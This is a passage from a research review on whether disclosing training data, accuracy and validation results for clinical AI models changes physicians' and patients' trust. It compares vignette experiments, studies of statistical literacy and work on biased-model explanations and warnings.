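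A clearer experiment would independently vary how well the training data represented a patient and how well the model performed in validation. Some physicians would see a well-represented patient and a poor validation result, and others would see a poorly represented patient and a good result. Either combination can occur in practice, and physicians then have to decide which fact matters more. The primary care trial instead varied how fully researchers described a tool.

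### Who took part and in what order they learned things

The researchers emailed invitations to 284 physicians at academic institutions between January and April 2023, offering a $50 gift card, and 32 took part. All were 40 or younger. Half were internal medicine residents, 13 were fellows in blood diseases and cancer, and only three were attendings. The volunteers may already have been interested in machine learning, and most oncologists who choose myeloma treatments have more experience than they do.

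*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that more experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less than their juniors did, so fewer older specialists might have switched to blue in case K. This doesn't mean they would have responded differently to the disclosure, because the review's finding is about how much clinicians trust AI, not how their trust changes when they are given information about a model. Hussain and colleagues expect clinicians at every level of training to have difficulty interpreting a model's output.

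Each participant read almost the same short text 12 times, in favourable and unfavourable versions, and could easily have guessed after a few cases that the researchers expected them to react to the statement about representation. The changes in perceived reliability may therefore be larger than they would be in practice.

The order of the cases was random, but the stages always came in the same order. Physicians chose a pill before they learned anything about the training cohort, so changing it afterwards meant reversing a decision they had just made. An experiment on another kind of AI advice suggests that sequence can matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians in that experiment deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The myeloma experiment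 had no group that read the warning before the prediction, so it can't show whether fewer than 29 physicians would then have chosen blue in case K.

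## Does a fuller description of a tool change physicians' opinion of it?

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), 420 primary care physicians in the United States read either a short or a longer description of a fictional tool, and the two groups' opinions of it did not reliably differ. The study tested the kind of general facts found on a printed model label, such as where the training data came from and how high the AUC was. Clinicians have to apply these facts to each patient themselves, whereas physicians in the myeloma experiment learned whether the model's training cohort included patients like the one they were treating.

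### Five sentences or ten

The tool was called MedAssist, and the patient was a 33-year-old woman. Some physicians read that she had symptoms of depression and had to decide whether to prescribe an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. Others read that she had symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and had to decide whether to refer her for a formal assessment. MedAssist scored her suitability for the prescription or referral, then recommended it if she was in the 95th percentile and advised against it if she was in the 52nd.

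The short description used five sentences to cover the hospital's use of MedAssist, how to operate it, and which patient records it used to calculate the score. The long description had ten sentences and added where developers had built and trained the tool, what data they had used, and its AUC. Kim and colleagues list no external validation among the added facts, and no comparison between the training cohort and the patient, a 33-year-old woman, so physicians had to judge for themselves whether the tool suited her.

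The researchers used what they call a SMART vignette, short for sequential multiple assignment randomised trial. In an ordinary vignette study, a computer assigns each participant a complete story at the start. Here it made three separate random choices as the survey went on:

1. It chose depression or ADHD, and the physician answered five questions about the patient.
2. It chose the short or the long description, and the physician answered nine questions about the tool.
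3. It chose MedAssist's recommendation, and the physician answered seven questions about the final decision.

The assignment of descriptions was weighted to keep the groups similar in size. If fewer physicians had received one version, the next physician had a two-in-three chance of getting it. Each physician read only one version, so the effect of the fuller description is the difference in opinion between two separate groups.

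The researchers invited 10,000 randomly selected specialists in family or internal medicine. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the same survey, reports that 513 responded and 420 gave complete, eligible answers. These physicians had practised for 18 years on average, making them much more experienced than the residents and fellows in the myeloma study. Four in five of them had never used AI in clinical practice when the survey ran, from May 2023 to January 2024. Physicians who know such tools better may react differently.

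### Ratings hardly moved

After seeing MedAssist's recommendation, physicians rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These ratings were the main outcomes. The table shows how much higher or lower they were with the long description. The 95% intervals are approximations calculated from the published p-values.

| Statement | Effect of the long description | p-value | p-value after correction | 95% interval |
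|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician is confident in the decision | +0.144 | 0.024 | 0.072 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| MedAssist's result improved that confidence | −0.024 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.24 to 0.19 |
| MedAssist improved the patient's care | +0.040 | 0.342 | 0.513 | −0.15 to 0.23 |

The first result is not significant after correction for the number of tests. Testing three outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. To account for this, the researchers tripled the lowest p-value from 0.024 to 0.072, which is above the usual limit of 0.05.

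Even if that effect is real, it is not clearly an effect on trust. Physicians given the long description were slightly more confident in their own decision, but they did not attribute the difference to MedAssist. A longer text might make people feel better informed without changing their opinion of the tool, which would be harmful for a clinician using a poor model.

The small fall in ratings has a p-value of 1.000 because the researchers used one-sided tests. They expected more information to improve ratings, so they tested only for a rise, and no fall could have been statistically significant, however large. One-sided tests are a poor choice for a study of disclosure, since frank information about a weak tool ought to lower trust. Here they probably didn't miss a large fall, because the intervals make an average drop of more than a quarter of a point unlikely.

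The exploratory ratings are better evidence on this point because the researchers tested them for differences in either direction. The exploratory ratings that physicians gave immediately after reading the description included trust in MedAssist to give consistent recommendations for all patients, whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and willingness to use it. None of these differed detectably between the short and long descriptions.

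The trust question did detect other differences. Physicians deciding on a prescription trusted MedAssist 0.21 points less than those deciding on a referral, and were more inclined to rely on their own examination. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the higher risk of prescribing. These differences are tentative because the researchers did not correct the exploratory results for the number of tests.

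### Decisions followed the recommendation

Ryan and colleagues found that the length of the description did not affect physicians' decisions either, so physicians' reliance on the tool does not seem to have changed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* warns that reliance may change even when confidence does not.

MedAssist's recommendation had a large effect. Among physicians who had not considered the woman a good candidate for treatment or referral, 67% decided to go ahead when the tool recommended it and 18% when the tool advised against it. Physicians who had considered her a good candidate changed their minds less often. About 22% did so when the tool advised against going ahead, compared with 5% when it recommended doing so.

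The 67% may overstate how many physicians abandoned a firm opinion. The trial's protocol, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, 2024), counts neutral answers as negative when the computer sorts physicians into groups. If Ryan and colleagues did the same in their analysis, some of the physicians counted as changing their opinion had been undecided.

Physicians also seemed to underestimate the tool's influence. In the group where 67% changed their decision, only 27% said they would have decided differently without MedAssist. Ryan and colleagues suggest that some may not have noticed its influence and others may not have wanted to admit it. Self-reports alone would therefore have been weak evidence that the description made no difference, but the result is more convincing because the description had no effect on decisions either.

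Many physicians who read the short description followed MedAssist's advice even though they knew nothing about its training or accuracy. Similarly, physicians in the myeloma experiment switched treatments before they had any information about the model's quality.

### Why the long description may have had so little effect

The team chose 420 participants to compare whole sequences of vignettes, not the two descriptions. Still, the precision of the results suggests that the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a point, so too small a sample is not a good explanation for the lack of a clear difference. The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect.

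Physicians may have assumed that someone had already tested MedAssist. Both descriptions mentioned that the hospital used it, and clinicians interviewed about the hepatitis C model took adoption by a respected institution as a sign of competent evaluation. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 report of experiments with physicians, the researchers did not tell participants whether the AI was validated or experimental, and thought they had probably believed it was validated and free of errors. If the MedAssist physicians made the same assumption, a respectable AUC would only have confirmed it. Neither study measured what participants assumed.

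Opposite reactions could also have cancelled out. One physician might be impressed by an AUC that another considers mediocre, leaving the average opinion unchanged. Kim's team predicted a similar split in its protocol, with more disclosure improving opinions among physicians familiar with AI and worsening them or having no effect among the rest. By 2026 the team also predicted that opinions would improve overall.

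The results did not support either prediction. The long description's effect on the rating of improved care was 0.225 points lower among physicians with previous exposure to AI than among those without it, the reverse of what the team expected. The difference is probably due to chance, though a one-sided test could not have confirmed a difference in this direction. Two-sided tests of the exploratory ratings found no sign that exposure changed the description's effect. Physicians could still have disagreed for reasons unrelated to their experience with AI, and comparing the spread of ratings in the two groups might show whether they did.

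Physicians who had used AI in research or practice, or knew it well, rated MedAssist's contribution to their confidence 0.27 points higher than other physicians did, and its contribution to the patient's care 0.35 points higher. But they did not trust the tool more. Kim and colleagues conclude that medical education should include training in AI. The trial only weakly supports that, because experience with AI was not randomised, and physicians who already liked such tools may have sought them out.

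A simpler possibility is that physicians skimmed past the extra sentences. Kim and colleagues point out that physicians are already overloaded with alerts and electronic information. They also note that in their earlier pilot study, *Assessing the impact of information on patient attitudes*, a slightly more detailed description increased patients' comfort and confidence. The paper on physicians reports no check of whether they remembered the AUC or the source of the training data, so its results cannot distinguish physicians who considered these facts and found them unimportant from those who barely read them.

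The researchers varied how much physicians learned about the tool but not how good the tool was, which is the trial's most serious limit as a test of disclosure. The additional information did not change average trust by much, but the trial can't show whether disclosure leads physicians to trust better tools more than worse ones.

### Other tests of stated accuracy

Two other studies told clinicians something about accuracy and also found no clear effect, but both are weaker than the MedAssist trial.

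Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, asked 585 clinicians, mostly from Britain, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands, how interested they would be in AI support for assessing depression. Each clinician first saw one of three descriptions, chosen at random. One did not mention accuracy, another asked the clinician to assume high accuracy, and the third gave empirical data on accuracy.

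Interest did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.204). Even an instruction to assume high accuracy had no clear effect, although it removes any doubt about whether the figures apply. But interest in a type of technology is different from trust in a particular model, and a clinician can believe that a tool is accurate and still not want it. Because of a fault in the survey software, the researchers knew which description a clinician had seen only for those recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the comparison covers 359 clinicians at most.

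In the other study, *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation*, Shimoo, Senoo and colleagues (2024) tried to show cardiologists that a model was better than they were. They built the model to judge whether a patient has had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, for more than a year, after which treatment to remove its source works less well. The model was right for 81.8% of 44 test patients. Ten cardiologists judged the same patients, first alone and then with the model's answer and an explanation of it. Another ten did the same after the researchers showed them how the first group had scored.

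| | Correct alone | Correct with the model | Final answers that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten cardiologists | 63.9% | 71.6% | 17.3% |
| Next ten, shown the first group's scores | 59.8% | 68.2% | 20.9% |

Both groups improved with the model's help, but each would have done better by always copying its answer. Knowing how poorly their colleagues had scored did not make the second group follow the model more closely.

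The intervention was mainly information about other cardiologists, so the study cannot isolate the effect of disclosing a model's accuracy. Shimoo and colleagues also do not report assigning participants to the groups at random. With ten people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from about four percentage points less disagreement in the second group to 11 points more. The direction of the difference is also uncertain because the paper's discussion section gives the first group's disagreement as 24.3%, not 17.3%.

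The cardiologists also had some reason for caution. The developers trained the model on 145 patients and tested it on 44 from the same hospital, with no external validation. With so few test patients, the measured accuracy of 81.8% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 68% to 90%.

Stated quality did matter when clinicians could compare tools. In *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, von Wedel and Hagist (2022) repeatedly asked 114 German radiologists to choose one of two hypothetical products or neither. The products differed in supplier, purpose, price, time saved and quality. Some found only abnormalities the radiologist would have found anyway, while others found ones the radiologist would have missed even after a long inspection.

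Radiologists preferred products that promised higher quality, although quality affected their choices less than time savings did (22% against 38% of the combined importance of the four features other than price). The evidence is indirect because they were choosing what to buy, not whether to believe a prediction, and they saw a promise of quality instead of validation results. It shows that physicians use information about quality when they can compare two levels of it side by side.

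### Why the myeloma and MedAssist results differ

The myeloma experiment found clear changes in perceived reliability, whereas the MedAssist trial found almost none. The two differed in several ways at once:

| | Myeloma experiment | MedAssist trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 physicians, mostly residents and fellows | 420 physicians with 18 years in practice on average |
| Main facts disclosed | Whether the training cohort included patients like this one, and accuracy in external validation | Where developers trained the tool, on what data, and its AUC |
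| Variation in content | Patient well represented in eight cases and not in four | No variation in the tool's quality |
| Timing | After the prediction and a first decision based on it | Before the recommendation |
| Comparison | Same physicians before and after disclosure, in 12 cases | Separate groups, with one description each |

Variation in the disclosed content explains much of the difference between the two experiments' results. In the myeloma experiment, perceived reliability rose for well-represented patients and fell for the others, so the average barely changed, much like the average ratings in the MedAssist trial. Disclosure did not raise trust uniformly in either experiment, and only the myeloma experiment could show trust moving in both directions.

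But constant content can't be the whole explanation. A favourable disclosure about the myeloma model raised perceived reliability by 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. This is above the intervals for both MedAssist ratings of the tool's contribution. The comparison is rough because the ratings measure different things, but it suggests that the long description had less effect than the favourable myeloma disclosure. One reason could be that the myeloma model was exceptionally accurate.

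Another reason could be that the myeloma physicians read a statement that the training cohort included people like their own patient. The MedAssist physicians would have had to recall who was in the training data, compare those people with the woman in the vignette and decide whether any difference mattered. The myeloma participants also said that the information about training data influenced them more than the information about modelling and validation, which fits this explanation.

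Repeated ratings may also have mattered, more likely because they let physicians compare statements than because they made a small experiment more sensitive. After a few cases, the myeloma physicians had seen both the favourable and the unfavourable statement. The MedAssist physicians saw a single AUC and had nothing to compare it with. The German radiologists, who did respond to stated quality, also saw two levels of it. Low sensitivity can't explain the MedAssist result, because that trial was large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 points.

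The existing data make it hard to separate the effect of contrast from that of relevance to the patient. One could analyse only the first case that each myeloma physician saw. If the statement about representation had a similar effect there, contrast could not be the main cause. But with 32 physicians divided between favourable and unfavourable cases, only a large effect would be detectable. The question matters for hospitals because a clinician usually sees one description of one model, as in the MedAssist trial, and has no description of a poor model to compare it with.

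The MedAssist physicians rated their trust straight after reading the description, so timing does not explain why their ratings stayed flat. Timing may still affect decisions. The myeloma physicians learned about the training cohort after choosing a treatment, and most kept their choice. But the MedAssist physicians read the description before deciding, and large numbers still followed the recommendation, so early disclosure without a warning is not enough to make physicians selective.

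Neither experiment gave physicians a general description with plainly bad news, such as an AUC of 0.63 at hospitals like their own. The closest evidence comes from interviews with five radiologists, done while preparing the German study. Von Wedel and Hagist had planned to include products whose quality was worse than a radiologist's, but dropped this option after the interviewees avoided any product described that way, whatever its other features.

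## Do clinicians understand what they are told?

The MedAssist physicians may have ignored the tool's AUC because they did not know how to interpret it. To use a performance figure, a clinician has to read it correctly, work out what it implies for the current patient, and take it into account when deciding what to do. Suppose a label gives a sensitivity of 90% for a model that flags patients with sepsis. One doctor may misread this as meaning that 90% of flagged patients have sepsis. Another may understand that the model flags 90% of patients who have sepsis, but not be able to say how likely a flagged patient is to have it. A third may correctly estimate that chance at one in five and still treat the alert as a diagnosis.

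### Reading the figure

Most doctors recognise the definition of a common measure, but fewer can define one themselves. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a 2015 systematic review, reports that 76% to 88% of doctors identified the correct definition of sensitivity, mostly in multiple-choice tests. In one of the reviewed studies, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, but only one could define any such measure when interviewed.

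Doctors were much less familiar with the AUC, which is the area under the ROC curve. In another of the reviewed studies, fewer than 1% of doctors said they knew and used likelihood ratios or ROC curves. Those figures are more than ten years old, but the Dutch clinicians Mingels interviewed also had trouble relating an AUC to their patients.

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but it is easy to misread an AUC of 0.78 as "right 78% of the time". At the district hospital, where 2.5% of patients deteriorate, a model that never flagged anyone would be right 97.5% of the time, yet its AUC would be 0.5 because it could not rank one patient above another.

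Model calibration can be even harder to understand. Researchers often summarise it with two numbers, an intercept (ideally 0) and a slope (ideally 1). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide by specialists in prediction models, calls these measures "harder to interpret" and does not consider them essential. For example, the district hospital's model predicts twice each patient's actual risk, which gives an intercept of about −0.8 and a slope close to 1. A doctor would need statistical training to work out from the −0.8 that the risk on the screen should be halved.

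Researchers don't know how many clinicians could do so, because they have mostly asked clinicians how much they know instead of testing them. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review, found 76 studies that assessed participants' knowledge of AI. Sixty-six relied on self-ratings, which the interviews with general practitioners suggest are too high. The other ten tested knowledge of what AI is and how people use it. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper, the ability to interpret external validation statistics is seldom required or tested.

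*Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* reports a questionnaire with 19 clinical respondents. They worked on European research projects that develop AI for cancer imaging, so they probably knew more about such AI than most of their colleagues. Of these respondents, 42% answered "I don't know" when asked whether they check new data before running a model on it. About 80% said they did not know how to analyse a model's errors, and 37% had never done an external validation.

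These answers are weak evidence about disclosure, since a doctor can understand a validation report without being able to produce one. But they do suggest that few clinicians could check a developer's statements themselves. Developers don't always analyse their models' errors. A third of the 30 technical respondents did so only when they had time or when a model performed badly.

### From the figure to the patient

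Most of the evidence on how doctors apply performance figures to patients comes from diagnostic tests. It carries over to models that flag patients, because the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, which means that it also correctly leaves 90% of patients without the outcome unflagged. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

| | Outcome in 10% of patients | Outcome in 1% of patients |
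|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged (90%) | 90 | 9 |
| Patients without the outcome | 900 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged (10%) | 90 | 99 |
| All flagged patients | 180 | 108 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 180 (50%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

The model is equally sensitive and specific at both hospitals, but its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, falls from 50% at the first to about 8% at the second. This is because the second hospital has fewer ill patients to find and more healthy ones to flag by mistake. At the district hospital, where 2.5% of patients have the outcome, the value would be about 19%. A label that gave only sensitivity and specificity would be identical at all three hospitals, so a doctor would have to supply the local rate herself to work out the positive predictive value.

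Doctors are bad at working out how likely a disease is from its prevalence and a test's accuracy. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul. One question gave them both figures and asked how likely the disease was after a positive result. The median answer was 95%, and the correct answer was 2%. After a negative result, they put the chance at 5%, when it was practically zero. One would expect these answers from people who looked at the test's accuracy and ignored how rare the disease was. Ataç and colleagues note that the technical terms may have confused some physicians, but a model label uses the same terms.

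In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 German physicians and 56 psychology and medical students eight problems of this kind, and also measured how sure the physicians were of their answers. Depending on the problem, between 57% and 93% of the physicians answered incorrectly. Four problems required an almost exact figure, which is a strict standard for a busy doctor. The other four were multiple choice with four options, and the physicians got these wrong 68% of the time on average, compared with the 75% expected from guessing.

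Hefter and colleagues combined correctness with confidence in a score from −4 (wrong and very certain) to 4 (right and very certain). The physicians averaged −0.55 and the students −0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specialists and senior physicians scored higher (−0.15) than residents (−1.24), but these groups had only 19 and 11 members. A doctor who is confidently wrong is harder to help than one who knows she is unsure, because she has no reason to look anything up.

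*Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* cites evidence that clinicians overestimate the meaning of a positive result, especially when the disease was unlikely to begin with. Deterioration and sepsis affect a small share of patients, so a nurse or doctor who reads "90% sensitive" on a model's label is likely to expect far fewer false alarms than she will get.

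Predictive value is easier to work out from counts of patients, like those in the table, than from percentages, but it is still difficult. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants, some of them medical professionals, failed to work it out from counts. A hospital can do the calculation for its clinicians with local data, but they must then understand that the result applies to their hospital and not to the model in general.

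### Acting on a model that is biased

Even clinicians who are shown evidence that a model is faulty may not act on it. In the best-known demonstration, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about real patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI help, they were right about 73% of the time.

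Jabbour and colleagues then showed each participant six AI predictions. Some came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had trained to be biased, such as one that predicted a high chance of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw each prediction explained by a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

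| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, prediction only | +2.9 percentage points |
| Accurate model, with heatmap | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model, with heatmap | about −9.0 percentage points |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. Yet they contained clues to the bias, and according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some highlighted low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. To benefit from this, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was using it as a sign of age, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Many participants had no reason to look for this, since nearly 67% did not know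 that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site.

The published accounts do not show that knowing about bias would have protected clinicians. A clinician may know that bias exists and still not recognise it in a heatmap.

Research since 2023 has not strengthened the case for explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with an AI's help. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 study in a simulated ward, suggests one reason. Physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe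 ones, but paid no more attention to the accompanying explanations. They rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but did not always reject it.

All of these studies tested explanations, so they are indirect evidence about disclosure. With a heatmap, clinicians have to discover a fault one patient at a time. A disclosure could state the fault directly, for example that the model overestimates the likelihood of pneumonia in people over 80. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a statement, and its effect could be much larger than 2.3 points.

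*Doctors vs. Algorithms* gives some reason for caution about that hope. Physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly divided into two groups, one highly sensitive to a medicine and the other hardly sensitive to it. The medicine worked equally well in both groups, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the patients' outcomes. They had to infer the error from a series of cases, which is harder than reading about it, but the result shows that an AI's classification can continue to influence physicians despite contrary evidence.

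### Teaching radiologists a model's strengths and pitfalls

A tutorial can improve clinicians' knowledge of a particular model. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* with 20 physicians from seven Dutch hospitals, most of them experienced radiologists. The model detected nodules on lung CT scans and estimated whether each was malignant. The tutorial used three example scans to show what the model did well and where it went wrong, including healthy tissue it had marked as a nodule and nodules it had missed.

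Ten participants only read this material. The other ten also answered four questions about what they expected of the model and received feedback on their answers. Ewals and colleagues expected this active version to work better.

Before the tutorial, participants averaged 5.7 out of 11 on a yes-or-no test of what the model could and could not do, about what they would have scored by guessing. Afterwards they averaged 8.6. Both versions of the tutorial improved scores significantly, and the active one was not detectably better. Using the model on seven more scans did not raise scores further, which fits the earlier finding that physicians learn little about a system's quality by working with it.

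Average trust, measured with 12 statements about the model, did not change significantly, but an overall rating can hide opposite changes. The study used a single model, so it could not show whether the tutorial would have increased radiologists' trust in a better one. It could also have missed a modest change, because the researchers had planned the sample to detect a very large difference in trust, two and a half standard deviations.

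The type of tutorial made no detectable difference to how participants used the model's advice. After seeing the advice, they changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, the estimated chance of cancer in 32 and the recommended follow-up in 12. Correct follow-up recommendations rose from 94 to 100. Every participant received a tutorial, so the experiment cannot show whether either version made radiologists more selective than no tutorial would have. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, a 2026 study of a course for general practitioners and internists, participants did better with AI after the course, but again no untrained group used the AI for comparison.

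The knowledge scores have limits too. Participants answered the same kind of questions shortly before and after being taught the answers, and the researchers did not test them again weeks later. The test also does not show how well they understood numbers. When the model labeled a nodule malignant with "high" confidence, the screen gave a positive predictive value of 38%, so most such nodules would be benign. A radiologist could score well on questions about the model's general pitfalls and still misjudge what "high" meant.

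Trust did fall significantly over the seven scans among the half of participants who saw each nodule's size, edges and other features presented as an explanation of the model's estimate. Some had noticed that nodules with similar features received different estimates. Two radiologists had produced the descriptions manually, but participants believed they came from the AI. Their doubts were reasonable given what they saw, but the inconsistency may have reflected a poor explanation rather than a poor model.

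### Is understanding necessary?

Teaching clinicians statistics may waste their time if a plain warning is enough to make them respond properly. Physicians in the myeloma experiment lowered their ratings when they learned that the training cohort included nobody like the patient, which they could understand without knowing what the AUC is. They also reacted sensibly to the model's failure to reproduce a trial, although some could not correctly describe the test.

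Vicente and Matute tested warnings on participants who were not clinicians. The participants classified invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. A general message that AI can be wrong and biased made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias in their own later decisions. They didn't need to understand why the AI was wrong for the warning to have this effect.

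Some clinicians also prefer instructions to numbers. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024) reports interviews about Q-ADDS, a score for spotting patients who are getting worse. Doctors wanted the probability of a specific event, such as respiratory failure, while nurses cared more about being told how to respond to each score. Nurses receive the alerts and doctors answer them, so the two groups may need to understand different things.

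The argument for making sure clinicians understand a disclosure is that from a warning alone they can learn to rely on a model less, but not how much less. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who did the task without AI made fewer errors than those who had the AI's help and the warning. The warned participants could easily have judged the samples by eye, yet they still followed some bad advice. In medicine the correct answer is rarely so easy to see, and a doctor who knows only that a model "may be inaccurate" cannot tell whether to discount its prediction slightly or ignore it.

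A warning can also lower trust when it should not. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), researchers told some users that an AI's stated confidence did not match its accuracy. Trust in the AI's predictions fell when the AI was overconfident, as it should. But it also fell, from 4.99 to 4.42, when the AI was underconfident and its predictions were more accurate than its stated confidence implied. The study did not involve clinical decisions, but the same could happen with a risk model. A doctor told that a model is "poorly calibrated" might dismiss a predicted risk of 20% when the true risk is 40%.

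Which argument is stronger depends on the decision. If nobody should use a model in pregnancy, an instruction saying so is enough, and explaining the training data adds little. The clinician needs more explanation when a prediction deserves only partial weight, because she has to judge how much. She needs to understand that, say, 19 of every 100 patients flagged on her wards go on to deteriorate, and that the figure would be different elsewhere. She doesn't need to derive a predictive value or interpret a calibration slope.

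A fair test would give clinicians either a good or a poor model, with only a warning, a warning and a local figure, or the same figure and a short lesson on using it. Teaching clinicians to understand the figure would be worth the time if the lesson made their reliance match the model's quality more closely than the warning alone did. Neither the tutorial study nor the warning experiments made that comparison.

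## Can presentation change trust when the model stays the same?

Even a clinician who understands every figure on a label depends on someone else's choice of which figures to show. The district hospital's invented results leave plenty of room for choice. With an alert threshold of 5%, its deterioration model flags 400 of every 1,000 patients, including 22 of the 25 who deteriorate. All of these descriptions are true:

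| Description of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| It catches 88% of patients who deteriorate | 22 of 25 |
| 99.5% of the patients it leaves unflagged do not deteriorate | 597 of 600 |
| It has an AUC of 0.78 | Ranking of all 1,000 patients |
| 94.5% of its alerts are false alarms | 378 of 400 |
| It predicts twice as many deteriorations as occur | 50 against 25 |

The second description sounds best but is the least informative, because 97.5% of the patients do not deteriorate. A company selling the model would probably start with the first two descriptions, but a nurse who has to answer the alerts most needs the fourth.

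The choice of measure on a patient label can mislead. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 people draft labels for two hypothetical heart tools. One was a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, with a stated accuracy of 84%. That figure was the app's positive predictive value, meaning that 84 of every 100 alerts were right. It doesn't measure how many episodes the app missed, and the label put sensitivity, specificity and the AUC behind a "read more" button. Six participants found the stated accuracy of the tools high enough to trust, and three were reassured by the number of patients in the evaluations. Four asked about the consequences of false positives and false negatives. Everyone saw the same measures, so we can't tell from the interviews whether a different headline figure would have changed anyone's trust.

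Physicians may be prone to the same confusion, since those interviewed about the heart-pump calculator used "accuracy" to mean different measures. But this evidence also comes from interviews.

### What people are told and what they see

A model's stated accuracy can influence how much lay people trust it. In experiments reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. Both affected participants' trust ratings and how often they changed their own predictions to match the model's. The effect of the stated accuracy depended on the accuracy they then observed.

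Statements about training data seem to work similarly. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) gave 430 users a prototype classification system and told some that people had labelled its training data well, and others that the labelling was poor. Good labelling made the data seem more credible, which raised trust in the system, but not when the system's results were racially biased. Users who noticed the bias trusted the system less, but their wish to use it again did not fall, according to Penn State, where the research took place.

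A follow-up, *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), found that most lay people shown skewed training data did not recognise the skew and instead judged the system's bias from its performance. In the example described by Penn State, every happy face in the data was white and every unhappy face was Black. Black participants were more likely to perceive bias when all the unhappy faces were Black.

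Letting people inspect training data can therefore look open without informing them. The myeloma physicians had an easier task because they read a plain statement that nobody like the patient was in the training cohort. But they had less chance to correct a false impression through experience, because a doctor may never learn whether a predicted risk of 20% was right, while a lay user can see at once that a system has misread a face.

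### Patients choosing between visits

The largest experiment on disclosed training data studied patients' choices. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a clinic would photograph the rash, and an AI would make an initial diagnosis. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs and rated their trust in both diagnoses. The researchers randomly varied six facts about every visit.

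| Fact about the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
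| AI trained on representative US data | No information on training data | +11.9 |
| AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people | No information on training data | No significant difference |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Trust ratings followed almost the same pattern. Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but how much more it mattered depends on the comparison. The 32.5-point difference is relative to an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few people would want. An AI better than a specialist scored only 13.4 points higher than one as good as a general practitioner, not much more than the gain from describing the data as representative instead of saying nothing about them. Every visit stated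 the AI's performance, so the experiment cannot show what a developer would lose by disclosing a poor result instead of withholding it.

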